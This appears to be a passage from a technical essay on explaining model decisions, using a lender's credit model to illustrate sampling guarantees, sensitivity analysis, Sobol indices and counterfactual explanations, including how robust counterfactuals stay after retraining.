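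The guarantee does not extend beyond the chosen distance. "A clean record secures approval" holds within one change of applicant 3, but the lender refuses someone with a clean record, unsteady income and high debt, who is two changes away. A customer who isn't told the distance could easily mistake the explanation for a general rule.

### Guarantees from sampling

A verifier needs access to the model's internals. An analyst who can only query the model can still get a guarantee that is "probably approximately correct". "Approximately" means the estimate is within a chosen margin of the true value, and "probably" means the sampling procedure achieves this with at least a chosen probability.

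Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use a standard formula for the number of queries. For a margin *m* and a probability of failure *q*, it is

*n* ≥ ln(2/*q*) / (2*m*²).

With the margin of error and the probability of exceeding it both set to 0.05, the analyst needs 738 queries. Suppose the analyst queries the lender about 738 random applicants with clean records, and it approves 553, or about 75 per cent. The analyst can then be 95 per cent confident that the true approval rate for the population sampled is between 70 and 80 per cent. The number of queries does not depend on how many inputs the model has, but halving the margin quadruples it.

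If every query returns the same decision, fewer queries are enough. After 59 approvals in a row, the analyst can be 95 per cent confident that the lender refuses at most 5 per cent of such applicants, although rarer refusals can still go unnoticed.

Anchors, a sampling method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018, searches for a short rule with high precision. Precision is the probability that a case satisfying the rule gets the same decision, so the rule is a probabilistic sufficient reason whose probability is estimated from samples. Koriche and colleagues point out that Anchors doesn't guarantee that the rule will be short. It adds facts until the estimated precision passes a threshold, and even a rule that lists every fact about the applicant would pass, because its precision is 1.

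Testing more candidate rules also raises the chance that a lucky sample makes one look better than it is. To keep the total probability of failure at 5 per cent over 100 candidates, an analyst can allow each one a 0.05 per cent probability of failure. The formula then requires 1,659 fresh queries per candidate instead of 738.

A rule with a precision of 95 per cent has exceptions, so it isn't a strict sufficient reason even if the precision estimate is accurate. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* counts a set of inputs as sufficient only if no change to the other inputs within a given distance alters the prediction. A single exception within that distance therefore disqualifies a rule.

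Koriche and colleagues extend sampled guarantees to explanations with weights. Each is a formula that uses at most *k* inputs and exactly reproduces the model's output for the case at hand. For a customer with an 8 per cent loan rate, it might attribute +11 percentage points to a short credit history and −3 to low debt. An analyst can estimate the formula's fidelity error, its average squared difference from the model over sampled cases. The customer is more interested in the relevance error, which is how often the model treats people differently when the formula gives them the same total.

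The relevance error is provably at most (1 + e<sup>−*σ*</sup>)<sup>*k*</sup> times the fidelity error, where *σ* controls how closely the samples cluster around the case. This factor is one divided by the probability that a sampled case matches the original on all *k* inputs. The factor is needed because, in the worst case, all of the formula's errors fall on cases with the same total.

With five inputs and *σ* = 3, each sampled input differs from the original about 5 per cent of the time and the factor is 1.3, so a fidelity error of 0.02 guarantees a relevance error below 0.03. With *σ* = 0, every combination of inputs is equally likely and the factor is 32, so the same fidelity error guarantees only a relevance error of at most 0.64.

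Clustering the samples around an applicant makes the guarantee tighter partly by leaving out cases where the explanation fails. For applicant 3, a clean record secures approval with probability 0.75 when *σ* = 0 but 0.998 when *σ* = 3, because samples with both unsteady income and high debt become very rare. Both figures are correct, but a customer who sees "99.8 per cent" needs to know that it describes people almost identical to applicant 3.

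Jin and colleagues apply sampling to feature attributions. They keep the inputs that an attribution method ranks highest, mask the rest, and repeatedly restore up to *r* of the masked inputs at random. Their "stability rate" is the proportion of these samples in which the prediction stays the same. In one example, a model recognised a sea turtle from the highest-ranked parts of a photograph, but restoring three more patches changed its prediction to "coral reef". An earlier method can rule out every such change, but only for a smoothed model that averages predictions over randomly masked inputs, and heavy smoothing reduces accuracy.

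An explanation can have a high stability rate even when restoring a single masked input would change the prediction. Jin and colleagues divided each image into 196 patches and kept the top quarter, leaving 147 masked. When *r* is ten, nearly every sample restores nine or ten patches. If restoring one particular patch always changed the prediction, that patch would appear in only about 7 per cent of samples, so the stability rate would be about 93 per cent. Masking is also harder to interpret outside images. The test masks an input by setting it to zero, which on a loan application could mean an income of zero.

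All these sampling-based guarantees apply only to the population the analyst sampled. If the analyst draws income and debt independently but they are correlated among real applicants, more queries will only give a more precise estimate for the wrong population. Sampling from recent applications helps as long as new applicants resemble recent ones.

An analyst can still give a guarantee if they can bound how much the real population differs from the sampled one. Suppose a reason fails for 2 per cent of the sampled cases that match it, and no kind of matching applicant is more than three times as common in reality as in the sampled population. The reason then fails for at most 6 per cent of real matching applicants, plus three times the sampling margin. This limit does not cover any kind of real applicant that the sampling never produces.

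## Using sensitivity analysis to explain a decision

When an analyst cannot obtain a proof, or the proof covers too little to be useful, they can use sensitivity analysis, which usually requires only queries to the model. The analyst decides what to vary and by how much, chooses which cases to query, runs the model on them, and reports the effects with their margins of error.

### Choosing what to vary

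A lender's model may produce a score, a probability of default and a yes-or-no decision, and an input can matter to one of these without mattering to another. A missed payment might lower an excellent applicant's score a lot without changing the decision to approve the application. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, therefore advise tying each analysis to a particular question rather than to the model in general.

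Some inputs have to change together. If a model uses both income and the ratio of debt to income, changing income alone makes the application inconsistent. The analyst can avoid this by treating the two as a group, or by recalculating the ratio each time income changes.

The analyst also has to choose a range for each input and, for most global methods, a joint distribution, which describes how often each combination of values occurs. These choices affect the results. For example, income will look unimportant if the analyst varies it by only a few pounds. Saltelli and colleagues warn that modellers may be tempted to adjust the ranges until the results look acceptable, so a report should explain where its ranges came from.

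### Changing one input at a time

The simplest design starts from a real case and changes each input in turn, restoring it before changing the next. With one new value per input, this takes one query more than the number of inputs, as *The Uranie platform* (2018) notes. The effect of input *i* is

*f*(*x* with *x*<sub>*i*</sub> changed) − *f*(*x*).

Applicant 2 of the three-input lender has late payments, unsteady income and high debt. For that applicant, the first four rows of this table are the whole design.

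| Change to applicant 2 | Decision |
|---|---|
| None | refusal |
| Clean record | refusal |
| Steady income | refusal |
| Low debt | refusal |
| Clean record and steady income | approval |
| Clean record and low debt | approval |
| Steady income and low debt | refusal |

An analyst who stopped after four queries might report that none of the three facts mattered, although two changes together can reverse the refusal.

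Each row is still true of the model, as long as the model always gives the same output for the same input and nobody has updated it since. But it is a mistake to infer from the single changes what a combination would do. Testing pairs as well takes three more queries here, and 190 more for a model with 20 yes-or-no inputs. For a question this specific, a few direct queries can be more reliable than a feature attribution. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, written for US banks, notes that varying several inputs at once can reveal unexpected interactions.

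For numerical inputs, an analyst can use the gradient, which is the list of derivatives ∂*f*/∂*x*<sub>*i*</sub>. Each derivative is the rate at which the output changes as one input moves by a tiny amount. With access to a neural network's internals, the analyst can calculate the whole gradient efficiently. It predicts the effect of a set of changes *h* as

*f*(*x* + *h*) ≈ *f*(*x*) + Σ *h*<sub>*i*</sub> ∂*f*/∂*x*<sub>*i*</sub>.

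This holds only when the changes are small enough, and the gradient doesn't show how small they must be. Suppose the lender replaces its rule with the smooth score *r*(*i* + *d* − *id*), where *r*, *i* and *d* measure payment record, income and debt from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Applicant 2 has 0 for all three. The derivative with respect to *r* is *i* + *d* − *id*, which is 0, and the other two are also 0. Judging by the gradient, no change would raise the score, but raising *r* and *i* to 1 takes it from 0 to 1.

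Gradients are even less useful for tree ensembles. A tree ensemble's output changes in steps, so its gradient is 0 almost everywhere and undefined at the steps.

### Screening many inputs

Morris screening, which dates from 1991, repeats the single changes from many starting points. The analyst picks a random case and changes the inputs one after another, in random order, without restoring them. Each step gives an elementary effect,

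*EE*<sub>*i*</sub> = [*f*(*x* with *x*<sub>*i*</sub> raised by Δ) − *f*(*x*)] / Δ.

One such path needs *k* + 1 queries for *k* inputs, and *The Uranie platform* reports that analysts usually run five to ten paths. Ten paths for a model with 20 inputs take 210 queries.

The analyst then calculates two figures for each input. The first, *μ*\*, is the average size of the input's elementary effects, ignoring their signs so that increases and decreases don't cancel. The second, *σ*, is the standard deviation of the elementary effects. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) uses these figures to sort inputs into those with negligible effects, those with large and constant effects, and those whose effects vary. An effect can vary because the input's influence is curved or because it depends on other inputs, and the analyst can't tell which from *σ*.

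For the three-input lender, *μ*\* is how often flipping an input reverses the decision. It is 0.75 for the payment record and 0.25 each for income and debt. *σ* is 0.43 for all three inputs. A yes-or-no input can't have a curved effect, so the variation in its effect must come from interactions here.

A short screening can miss an input that matters. With five paths, there is a 24 per cent chance that income will show no effect, and with ten paths the chance is still 6 per cent. Screening is therefore a reasonable way to decide which inputs deserve more queries, but finding no effect over a few paths doesn't prove that an input is redundant. Scholbeck and colleagues note that analysts in sensitivity analysis commonly screen inputs before using methods that need more computation, and that machine-learning researchers discuss such workflows much less.

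### Sobol indices

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide up the output's variance, a measure of how widely it varies across a population. The standard version assumes that the inputs are independent. An input's first-order index is

*S*<sub>*i*</sub> = V[E(*f* | *x*<sub>*i*</sub>)] / V(*f*),

where E is an average and V a variance. It is the share of the variance that an analyst could expect to remove by learning that input alone. The total index is

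*T*<sub>*i*</sub> = E[V(*f* | all inputs except *x*<sub>*i*</sub>)] / V(*f*),

the share that would remain, on average, if the analyst knew everything except that input.

We can calculate both by hand for the lender if we count approval as 1 and refusal as 0 and assume the inputs are independent and evenly split. The lender approves three of the eight kinds of applicant, so the variance of its decisions is 3/8 × 5/8 = 15/64. The approval rate is 3/4 with a clean payment record and 0 with a late one, and the variance of those two averages is 9/64. The first-order index for the payment record is 9/64 divided by 15/64, or 0.60.

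To find the total index for the record, suppose we know an applicant's income and debt but not their record. In a quarter of cases, income is unsteady and debt is high, and the lender refuses regardless of the record, so the variance is 0. In the other three quarters, the record determines the decision, so the variance is 1/4. The average variance is 3/16, or 12/64. Dividing this by the decision's total variance, 15/64, gives a total index of 12/15.

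| Input | First-order index | Total index | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Income | 0.067 | 0.267 | 0.20 |
| Debt | 0.067 | 0.267 | 0.20 |

The gap comes from interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on another. The first-order indices add up to 0.73, and interactions account for the remaining 0.27. The total indices add up to 1.33 because each interaction counts towards every input involved. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) describes a version of the Shapley value that divides each interaction equally among the inputs involved. It gives 0.689 for the payment record and 0.156 for each of the others, which add up to 1 apart from rounding.

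Interactions can make up most of an input's influence. *sensobol* (Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues, 2021) analyses a model of population growth in which the growth rate has a first-order index of only 0.03 but a total index of 0.76. Most of the variance comes from the interaction between the growth rate and the initial population.

Sobol indices depend on the population as well as the model. If 90 per cent of the lender's applicants had clean records, the first-order index for the payment record would fall from 0.60 to 0.23, the same as for income. The lending rule would be unchanged, but payment records would vary less between applicants. Francom and Nachtsheim point out that taking the logarithm of an output can also change its Sobol indices substantially. They describe an alternative, the delta index, which measures how much fixing an input changes the output's whole distribution and is unaffected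 by taking the logarithm.

### Estimating the indices

With more inputs, an analyst has to estimate the indices from a sample. The standard design, as Puy and colleagues explain it, has three steps:

1. Draw two independent sets of *N* random cases, *A* and *B*.
2. For each input *i*, make a copy of *A* in which the values of that input come from *B*. Call it *A*<sub>*i*</sub>.
3. Run the model on every case in *A*, *B* and the *k* copies.

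Matching cases in *A* and *A*<sub>*i*</sub> differ only in input *i*, so the differences between their outputs give the total index:

*T*<sub>*i*</sub> ≈ (1/2*N*) Σ [*f*(*A*) − *f*(*A*<sub>*i*</sub>)]² / V(*f*).

Matching cases in *B* and *A*<sub>*i*</sub> have only input *i* in common, and the extent to which their outputs move together gives the first-order index:

*S*<sub>*i*</sub> ≈ (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*B*) [*f*(*A*<sub>*i*</sub>) − *f*(*A*)] / V(*f*).

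The design takes *N*(*k* + 2) queries, or 22,000 for *k* = 20 inputs and *N* = 1,000, which is 22 seconds at a thousand queries a second. Estimating a separate index for every combination of inputs would take 2<sup>*k*</sup>*N* queries by the formula in *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis* (2025), which is more than a billion in this example.

The estimates need margins of error, which the analyst can get without further queries by recalculating the indices from many random resamples of the same results. Puy and colleagues do this for a standard test function with eight inputs. After 10,240 queries, the 95 per cent interval for the most important input still ran from 0.58 to 0.85 for its first-order index and from 0.73 to 0.87 for its total index. Because the intervals overlap, they alone do not establish that the input interacts with others, although the function's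 formula shows that it does.

The analysis also includes a dummy input that has no influence on the model. Sampling error can make its estimated index larger than 0, so the analyst uses that estimate as a threshold. The third input had a total index of 0.035, below the threshold, so the analysis could not distinguish it from an input with no effect.

If queries are slow or the vendor limits them, the analyst can instead query an emulator, a faster model fitted to imitate the original. Francom and Nachtsheim tested this on a model of metal strength with ten inputs. An emulator built from 1,000 queries gave sensitivity indices that matched those from two million direct queries. Direct sampling became more accurate than the emulator only after tens of thousands of queries. But that model is a smooth physical formula, and an emulator may be less accurate for a credit model with many thresholds.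 Any error in the emulator also carries over into the indices.

### Combinations that the analysis misses

Testing every combination on a grid is as impractical as listing every yes-or-no case, because ten values for each of 20 inputs give 10²⁰ combinations. Even a complete grid would miss the values between its points, where the model could behave differently.

One-at-a-time designs need less computation because they leave nearly all combinations of inputs untested. Saltelli and colleagues picture the possible inputs as a cube with the starting case at its centre. Changing one input at a time tests only points on straight lines through the centre, all of which lie within the largest ball that fits inside the cube. With three inputs, that ball fills about half the cube, but with ten it fills only 0.25 per cent.

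To find out how common this mistake is, Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 of the most-cited recent papers on sensitivity analysis, drawn from 19 subject areas. They report that 42 per cent failed to explore the inputs properly. Some papers were unclear about their method or about whether their model was linear, and changing one input at a time is enough for a linear model. The share falls to just over 20 per cent if the unclear papers get the benefit of the doubt, and rises to 65 per cent if a lack of clarity counts as a flaw. The 280 also include 24 papers that only estimated how uncertain the output was, without tracing that uncertainty to any input.

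The review covers scientific models from papers published between 2012 and 2017, so its percentages don't show how often lenders make the same mistake. Its criticism applies to claims about a model as a whole. If a refused applicant asks what would have happened if their record had been clean and everything else the same, changing only the record is the right test.

Random sampling explores far more of the cube, but it can include cases that would never occur, because the standard Sobol design combines values from different people. If one sampled applicant is 22 years old and another has 30 years of credit history, the design may query the model about an applicant with both. The model will return an output even though its training data included no such applicant. Scholbeck and colleagues acknowledge that such a query accurately shows what the model does, but they question the value of an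 explanation that reflects nothing in the real world. They mention, as one remedy, measuring elementary effects or derivatives only where the training data are dense.

Correlation also changes what the indices mean. Suppose income and debt are both favourable or both unfavourable for 90 per cent of the lender's applicants, while each is still favourable for half of them and the payment record is independent of both. The same formulas then give income a first-order index of 0.25 but a total index of only 0.11. With independent inputs, the total index can never be smaller than the first-order index. It is smaller here because income predicts a lot about the decision by itself, partly by indicating debt, but adds little once debt is known. The difference between the two indices therefore no longer measures interaction. The Shapley version still adds up to 1, giving about 0.57 to the payment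 record and 0.22 to each of the others, because it divides the overlap between income and debt equally.

### From populations to single cases

A global index gives little information about one person. Applicants 1 and 2 have the same indices, even though a clean record alone would reverse applicant 1's refusal but not applicant 2's. Sobol indices also have no sign, so they don't show whether a higher income helps or hurts an applicant. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) therefore recommends using them alongside methods such as SHAP, which explain individual cases and show the direction of effects.

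*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) adapts the indices to single cases by applying them to one image at a time. The method varies masks that hide parts of the image to different degrees, and the indices measure how much each part contributes to the variation in the model's output. A lender could similarly vary an applicant's details within a realistic range. The result would describe the effect of changes around that applicant, but it would still be an average over those changes.

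Other work uses emulators that give the Sobol indices directly. *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos* (2025) fits a polynomial to an image classifier and calculates the indices from the polynomial's coefficients. *From Heat Stress to Perception* (2026) does the same for models that predict how hot or cold people feel.

Scholbeck and colleagues argue that sensitivity analysis and machine learning have often developed the same ideas separately. The breakdown of a model into single effects and interactions, on which Sobol indices depend, dates from 1948. Machine-learning researchers later redeveloped part of it as "partial dependence", the average output at each value of an input. Sensitivity analysts also define their aims before choosing a measure. They use first-order indices to find which input would reduce the variance most if it were known,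 and total indices to find inputs they can safely ignore. In machine learning, the method often determines what "importance" means.

### Bounding the output over a whole region

Neural-network verifiers can rule out the exceptions that sampling might miss. One approach, verified perturbation analysis, calculates a lower and an upper limit such that

lower limit ≤ *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≤ upper limit

for every change *δ* up to a chosen size *ε*. The simplest version passes ranges through the network instead of single values. If a neuron adds one input between 0.2 and 0.4 to another between 0.5 and 0.6, its output must be between 0.7 and 1.0. The analyst repeats this calculation layer by layer until it reaches the output.

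The limits are always valid but can be loose. For example, if a network subtracts an input from itself, the result is always 0, but a calculation that treats the input's two appearances as unrelated gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2 when the input lies between 0.2 and 0.4. More elaborate versions track how neurons depend on one another, which gives tighter limits but takes longer.

In *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022) use these limits to define a measure of importance called EVA. They first calculate how far any other answer's score could rise above the score of the model's actual answer. They then hold one group of inputs fixed, calculate this again, and take the drop as the group's importance.

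Suppose a network gives separate scores for refusal and approval, and refuses an applicant. If every input can vary within the allowed distance, the refusal score might fall as low as 0.3 and the approval score might rise as high as 0.7, so approval could lead by 0.4. With the payment record fixed, the limits are 0.6 for refusal and 0.4 for approval, which gives a lead of −0.2. The payment record's importance is the difference between the two leads, 0.6. Because the second lead is negative, no change to the other inputs within the allowed distance can reverse the refusal, so the payment record is a sufficient reason for it within that distance.

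The proof doesn't extend to the importance scores. Each score is the difference between two upper limits, and if one limit is looser than the other, an input can seem more or less important than it is. Tighter limits improved the explanations in Fel and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits. Compared with simply passing ranges through the network, a combination of three bounding methods reduced the average possible lead from 4.58 to 1.55 and raised one measure of fidelity (how closely an explanation's predictions match what the model does) from 0.22 to 0.43. Explaining 500 digits took 1.3 seconds, compared with 335 seconds for a method that searches for adversarial examples.

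Fel and colleagues could not calculate useful limits through every layer of a much larger network trained on photographs. Instead, they sampled changes to each photograph, recorded the lowest and highest values of each neuron in the second-to-last layer, and calculated limits only from there to the output. This made explanations possible, at about a minute each. But a sample can miss the most extreme values, so the limits may be too narrow, and they no longer prove anything about the whole region.

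## Using counterfactual explanations

To find a counterfactual explanation, an analyst starts with the decision they want and looks for a change to the inputs that would produce it, whereas in sensitivity analysis they start with the change. A lender might tell a refused applicant, "We would have approved you if you had earned £3,000 more." In 2025 the European Union's Court of Justice indicated that saying how different data would have changed the result could be an adequate explanation.

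### Ways to search

For a model *f*, a person with inputs *x* and a desired decision *y*, the nearest counterfactual is the input *x*′ that solves

minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) = *y*,

where *d* measures distance. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, replace the strict condition with a penalty for missing the target:

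minimise *λ*(*f*(*x*′) − *y*)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′).

Their search starts at a random input and follows the gradient towards a lower total. It raises *λ*, which increases the penalty for missing the target, until the output is close enough. The search can get stuck at an input that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so they repeat it from several random starts and keep the best result.

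Gradient search suits neural networks, but not tree ensembles, whose gradient is 0 almost everywhere. Artelt and colleagues report that analysts commonly use evolutionary search for tree ensembles and for categorical inputs. It repeatedly alters the best candidates found so far. Neither kind of search normally proves that the counterfactual it finds is the nearest one to the original input.

For a linear model, integer programming can provide that proof. The analyst lists the values each input could take and assigns a penalty to every change, and a solver looks for the combination with the lowest total penalty that reaches the approval threshold. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju, 2020) describes a version by Ustun, Spangher and Liu that considers only values already found in the data.

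Suppose an applicant needs eight more points. Paying off a credit card adds five points and takes 2 units of effort, another year in the same job adds three points for 1.5 units, and a pay rise adds four points for 2.5 units. Paying off the card and staying another year together add the eight points for 3.5 units. No change adds more than 2.5 points per unit, so eight points must take at least 3.2 units. This combination is therefore within 10 per cent of the minimum, and the solver can prove that it is the minimum by ruling out the remaining combinations.

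The simplest method is to search past applications for the most similar person whom the model approves. It works with any model, and it can't produce an absurd combination of inputs, because a real person had those inputs. But the nearest approved past case is often much further from the applicant than the nearest possible input that the model would approve.

### Proving that no smaller change would work

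An analyst can prove that a counterfactual changes the decision by querying the model once, regardless of how they found the counterfactual. To prove that it is the nearest one, they must show that no closer input changes the decision.

If a model has 50 yes-or-no inputs, an analyst can test every change to three or fewer of them in seconds. But if a lender's software finds a counterfactual that changes ten inputs, trying all 3.2 billion smaller changes would take more than a month at a thousand queries a second.

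A lower bound on the distance to the nearest counterfactual can replace the exhaustive search. If a neural-network verifier proves that no change within a distance of 0.4 reverses the decision, and the software has found a counterfactual at 0.5, the nearest one is between 0.4 and 0.5 away.

Finding the nearest counterfactual is NP-complete for neural networks and tree ensembles, so a lender might settle for one that is nearly the nearest. But Artelt and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a counterfactual within roughly ln *n* times the smallest distance for every network with *n* neurons. For 1,000 neurons, that factor is about seven.

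Their own theorems concern the sum of penalty and distance that Wachter and colleagues minimise. They cover neural networks with one hidden layer, ensembles that average the outputs of trees, and nearest-neighbour models, which copy the outcomes of the most similar past cases. For all three, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a sum within even an exponentially large factor of the minimum, again unless P = NP. The theorems assume yes-or-no inputs and limit how much distance any change can add, so a sum that far above the minimum must come from an input that misses the target. The hard part is therefore finding out whether any input reaches the target.

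A lender's software can still check each counterfactual before printing it, so the lender can truthfully write "we would have approved you if" in a letter. It should not write "the least you needed to change was" unless a solver has finished or supplied a lower bound. If the search finds nothing, the lender can't conclude that nothing would have worked. These are worst-case results, and they leave continuous inputs largely unexplored. Artelt and colleagues suggest looking for a useful counterfactual instead of the best one.

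### Choices that shape the answer

Even a counterfactual proven to be the nearest is nearest only by a particular measure of distance. Wachter and colleagues illustrate this with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. For one student with a below-average prediction, they used three measures of distance to search for the nearest input with an average prediction.

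| | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| The student's actual inputs | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Nearest by squared differences | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Nearest by squared differences, scaled | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Nearest by absolute differences, scaled | 2.7 | 34.9 |

Without scaling, a one-point change in grade average counts the same as a one-point change in exam score, although exam scores vary far more. The search therefore raised the grade average to 8.4, about twice the usual American maximum, because doing so added little to the measured distance. Squaring the differences also favours small changes to many inputs, while absolute differences favour changing only a few. Wachter and colleagues recommend absolute differences, each divided by the input's median absolute deviation, which is its typical distance from the median.

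That scale comes from the lender's data and doesn't reflect the applicant's circumstances. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) imagine two lenders. The first lender's data equate a year in the job with $5,000 of income, and the second's equate it with $10,000. If an applicant needs either another year in the job or another $8,000 of income, the first lender will tell them to wait and the second will tell them to earn more, even if both use the same rule to decide. Barocas and colleagues argue for measuring how much money, effort or time each change would take, but this differs from person to person and the lender rarely knows it.

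The analyst also decides which inputs the search may change. If the explanation is meant as advice, it makes sense to exclude anything the applicant can't change. But someone who wants to contest a decision may need to know that it depended on their age or race, and a search that excludes those inputs can't reveal this. In the law school example, the nearest counterfactuals for both black students changed their race as well as their exam score, which showed that the prediction depended on race. The counterfactuals for the three white students did not change their race, but Wachter and colleagues warn that this is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

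Several counterfactuals may also be equally near. Applicant 2 of the three-input lender needs a clean payment record plus either steady income or low debt, and both options require two changes. The lender chooses which one to put in the letter, and Barocas and colleagues point out that this gives it power over the applicant. For example, a lender could describe how to qualify for a loan at the interest rate that earns it the most, without mentioning that a different change would bring a cheaper loan.

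Giving applicants several different counterfactuals reduces this power, and the repeated random starts often produce them without extra computation. DiCE, a widely used program, deliberately searches for a varied set. But enough counterfactuals would eventually reveal the model, which is a drawback for the lender.

### From the model to the world

A counterfactual explanation that begins "If your income had been £50,000 and everything else the same" describes the model. An applicant may read it as advice, but people can rarely change one fact about themselves without changing others.

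Barocas and colleagues give the example of a lender that considers income and time in the current job. Suppose the lender adds income in thousands of pounds to five times the years in the job, and approves applicants who score at least 60. An applicant who earns £45,000 after two years scores 55, so the counterfactual is that they would have been approved with an income of £50,000. If they get a new job at that salary, their time in the job drops to zero, their score falls to 50 and the lender refuses them again. If they stay for six months and get a rise of only £2,500, they reach 60. A letter giving this counterfactual would have described the model correctly and still led them to make the wrong move, particularly if it didn't mention that time in the job counted.

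Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave out causal models, which are difficult to build and to explain to the public. They also argue that counterfactuals can help people find mistakes in their data. Leaving out causal models is defensible for that purpose, because correcting a late payment recorded in error leaves everything else the same.

Applicants may also raise their income by slightly more or less than the letter specified, and a model's decision for either amount can differ from its decision for the exact value. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes work that computes whole regions of counterfactuals instead of single points. Telling someone that any income between two figures would have been enough leaves more room for error.

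### When the lender retrains the model

An applicant may need a year to make the changes a counterfactual explanation suggests, and by then the lender may have a new model. A search for the nearest counterfactual tends to stop just past the boundary between refusal and approval, so a small shift in the boundary can lead to another refusal.

Rawal and colleagues estimate the damage for linear models by assuming that the distance past the boundary follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1/*ρ*. If retraining moves the boundary a distance *δ* against applicants, the share of counterfactuals that stop working is

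1 − e<sup>−*ρδ*</sup>.

With an average distance of 0.1 and a shift of 0.05, that is 39 per cent. Larger recommended changes would remain valid more often, but the applicant would have to do more.

They also trained pairs of models with the same settings, one on older data and one on newer data, and measured the share of the first model's counterfactuals that failed on the second. It ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. With logistic regression on bail records from 1978 and 1980, counterfactuals from gradient search failed 98 per cent of the time, although both models were at least 94 per cent accurate. With boosted trees, an ensemble in which each tree corrects the errors of earlier ones, fewer than 1 per cent failed.

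The counterfactuals were not reliable for any type of model. With German credit data before and after a correction, 4 per cent failed for logistic regression and 24 per cent for boosted trees. With a method that used a causal model of the inputs, 96 per cent failed for a random forest (an ensemble of trees trained on random samples of the data).

Barocas and colleagues report a proposal by Wachter and colleagues that the law should treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise. An applicant who made the recommended changes would get the loan even if the model had changed since. The lender would therefore bear the risk of retraining.

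The technical alternative is to search for counterfactuals that will remain valid when the model changes. The survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024) describes guarantees that hold for every model whose parameters differ from the current ones by at most a set amount. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) likewise derives a bound for a given size of change. Other guarantees are probabilistic. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024) looks for a counterfactual that will remain valid after random retraining with at least a chosen probability, and *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) also requires the counterfactual to resemble real data.

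An analyst can estimate that probability by sampling retrained models, just as they would sample queries. If 32 randomly retrained models all approve the changed applicant, the analyst can be over 95 per cent confident that at least 90 per cent of such models would do the same. This conclusion applies only to the kinds of retraining the analyst tried.

Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, compare six robust methods and two ordinary ones on four data sets. They test each counterfactual on 200 changed versions of the neural network that produced it. The eight kinds of change include new random starting weights, resampled training data, different network sizes and small random shifts in the weights. The table gives results for HELOC, a data set about applicants for American home-equity credit. Distance is the average change per input, scaled by the median absolute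 deviation.

| Method | How it searches | Still valid after a change | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | gradient search for the nearest | 52.1% | 0.44 |
| Nearest past case | most similar favourable case | 83.1% | 0.86 |
| APΔS | tests random small shifts in the weights | 94.7% | 0.36 |
| BetaRCE | tests a sample of retrained models | 97.8% | 0.92 |
| RNCE | certifies against all small shifts in the weights | 99.2% | 0.95 |
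| RobX, balanced | moves towards a stable favourable case | 100.0% | 0.96 |
| RobX, strict | the same, with a higher stability threshold | 100.0% | 1.37 |

Nearly half of the ordinary counterfactuals failed on the changed models. Most of the robust methods avoided this by requiring roughly twice as much change to the input. APΔS seems to avoid this trade-off here, but on breast cancer data only 58.5 per cent of its counterfactuals remained valid.

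The formal guarantees covered only the mildest changes. Small shifts in the weights altered 0.95 per cent of the networks' predictions on average, compared with 4.9 per cent for retraining on resampled data. On the breast cancer data, 94 per cent of APΔS's counterfactuals remained valid after the small shifts it was designed for, but only 11 per cent did after retraining from new starting weights. RNCE also did well under retraining, but Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute that to how they retrained the networks, not to RNCE's certificate. None of the eight kinds of change used data from a later period, so even a score of 100 per cent doesn't show that a counterfactual would remain valid after a recession.

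Some robust counterfactuals didn't work on the original model either. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), which introduced an early robust method called ROAR, reported no loss of validity on the original model. But in the later benchmark, ROAR used a linear approximation of each network, and 27 per cent of its counterfactuals on wine-quality data failed on the network they were meant to explain. Running each counterfactual through that network once would have revealed these failures.

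### Checking whether the person can change the outcome

Recourse is a change that a person can make to reverse a model's decision about them. Some people have no recourse. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that refuses people who are both at least 60 and applying for a second time. These applicants can't become younger or undo their first application, so the refusal is permanent.

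To detect such cases, Kothari and colleagues compute a person's reachable set, every combination of inputs the person could attain. The analyst first writes the constraints. For example, the number of accounts must be a whole number, and two more years of account history must add two years to the person's age. A solver finds the nearest combination that satisfies the constraints, adds it to the set, excludes it from further searches and repeats until none are left. To keep the search manageable, the program handles unrelated groups of inputs separately.

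The analyst then queries the model on every member of the set. A single approval proves that recourse exists. If the model refuses every member, this proves that there is no recourse only when the set is complete; otherwise the result is inconclusive. The set doesn't depend on the model, so a lender can reuse it to compare models.

An analyst can sometimes show that an applicant has recourse without querying the model. Suppose 10 per cent of the people in the data who repaid their loans have inputs in the applicant's reachable set, and the model wrongly refuses only 8 per cent of all those who repaid. The model must then approve some of the people in the set, so the applicant has recourse.

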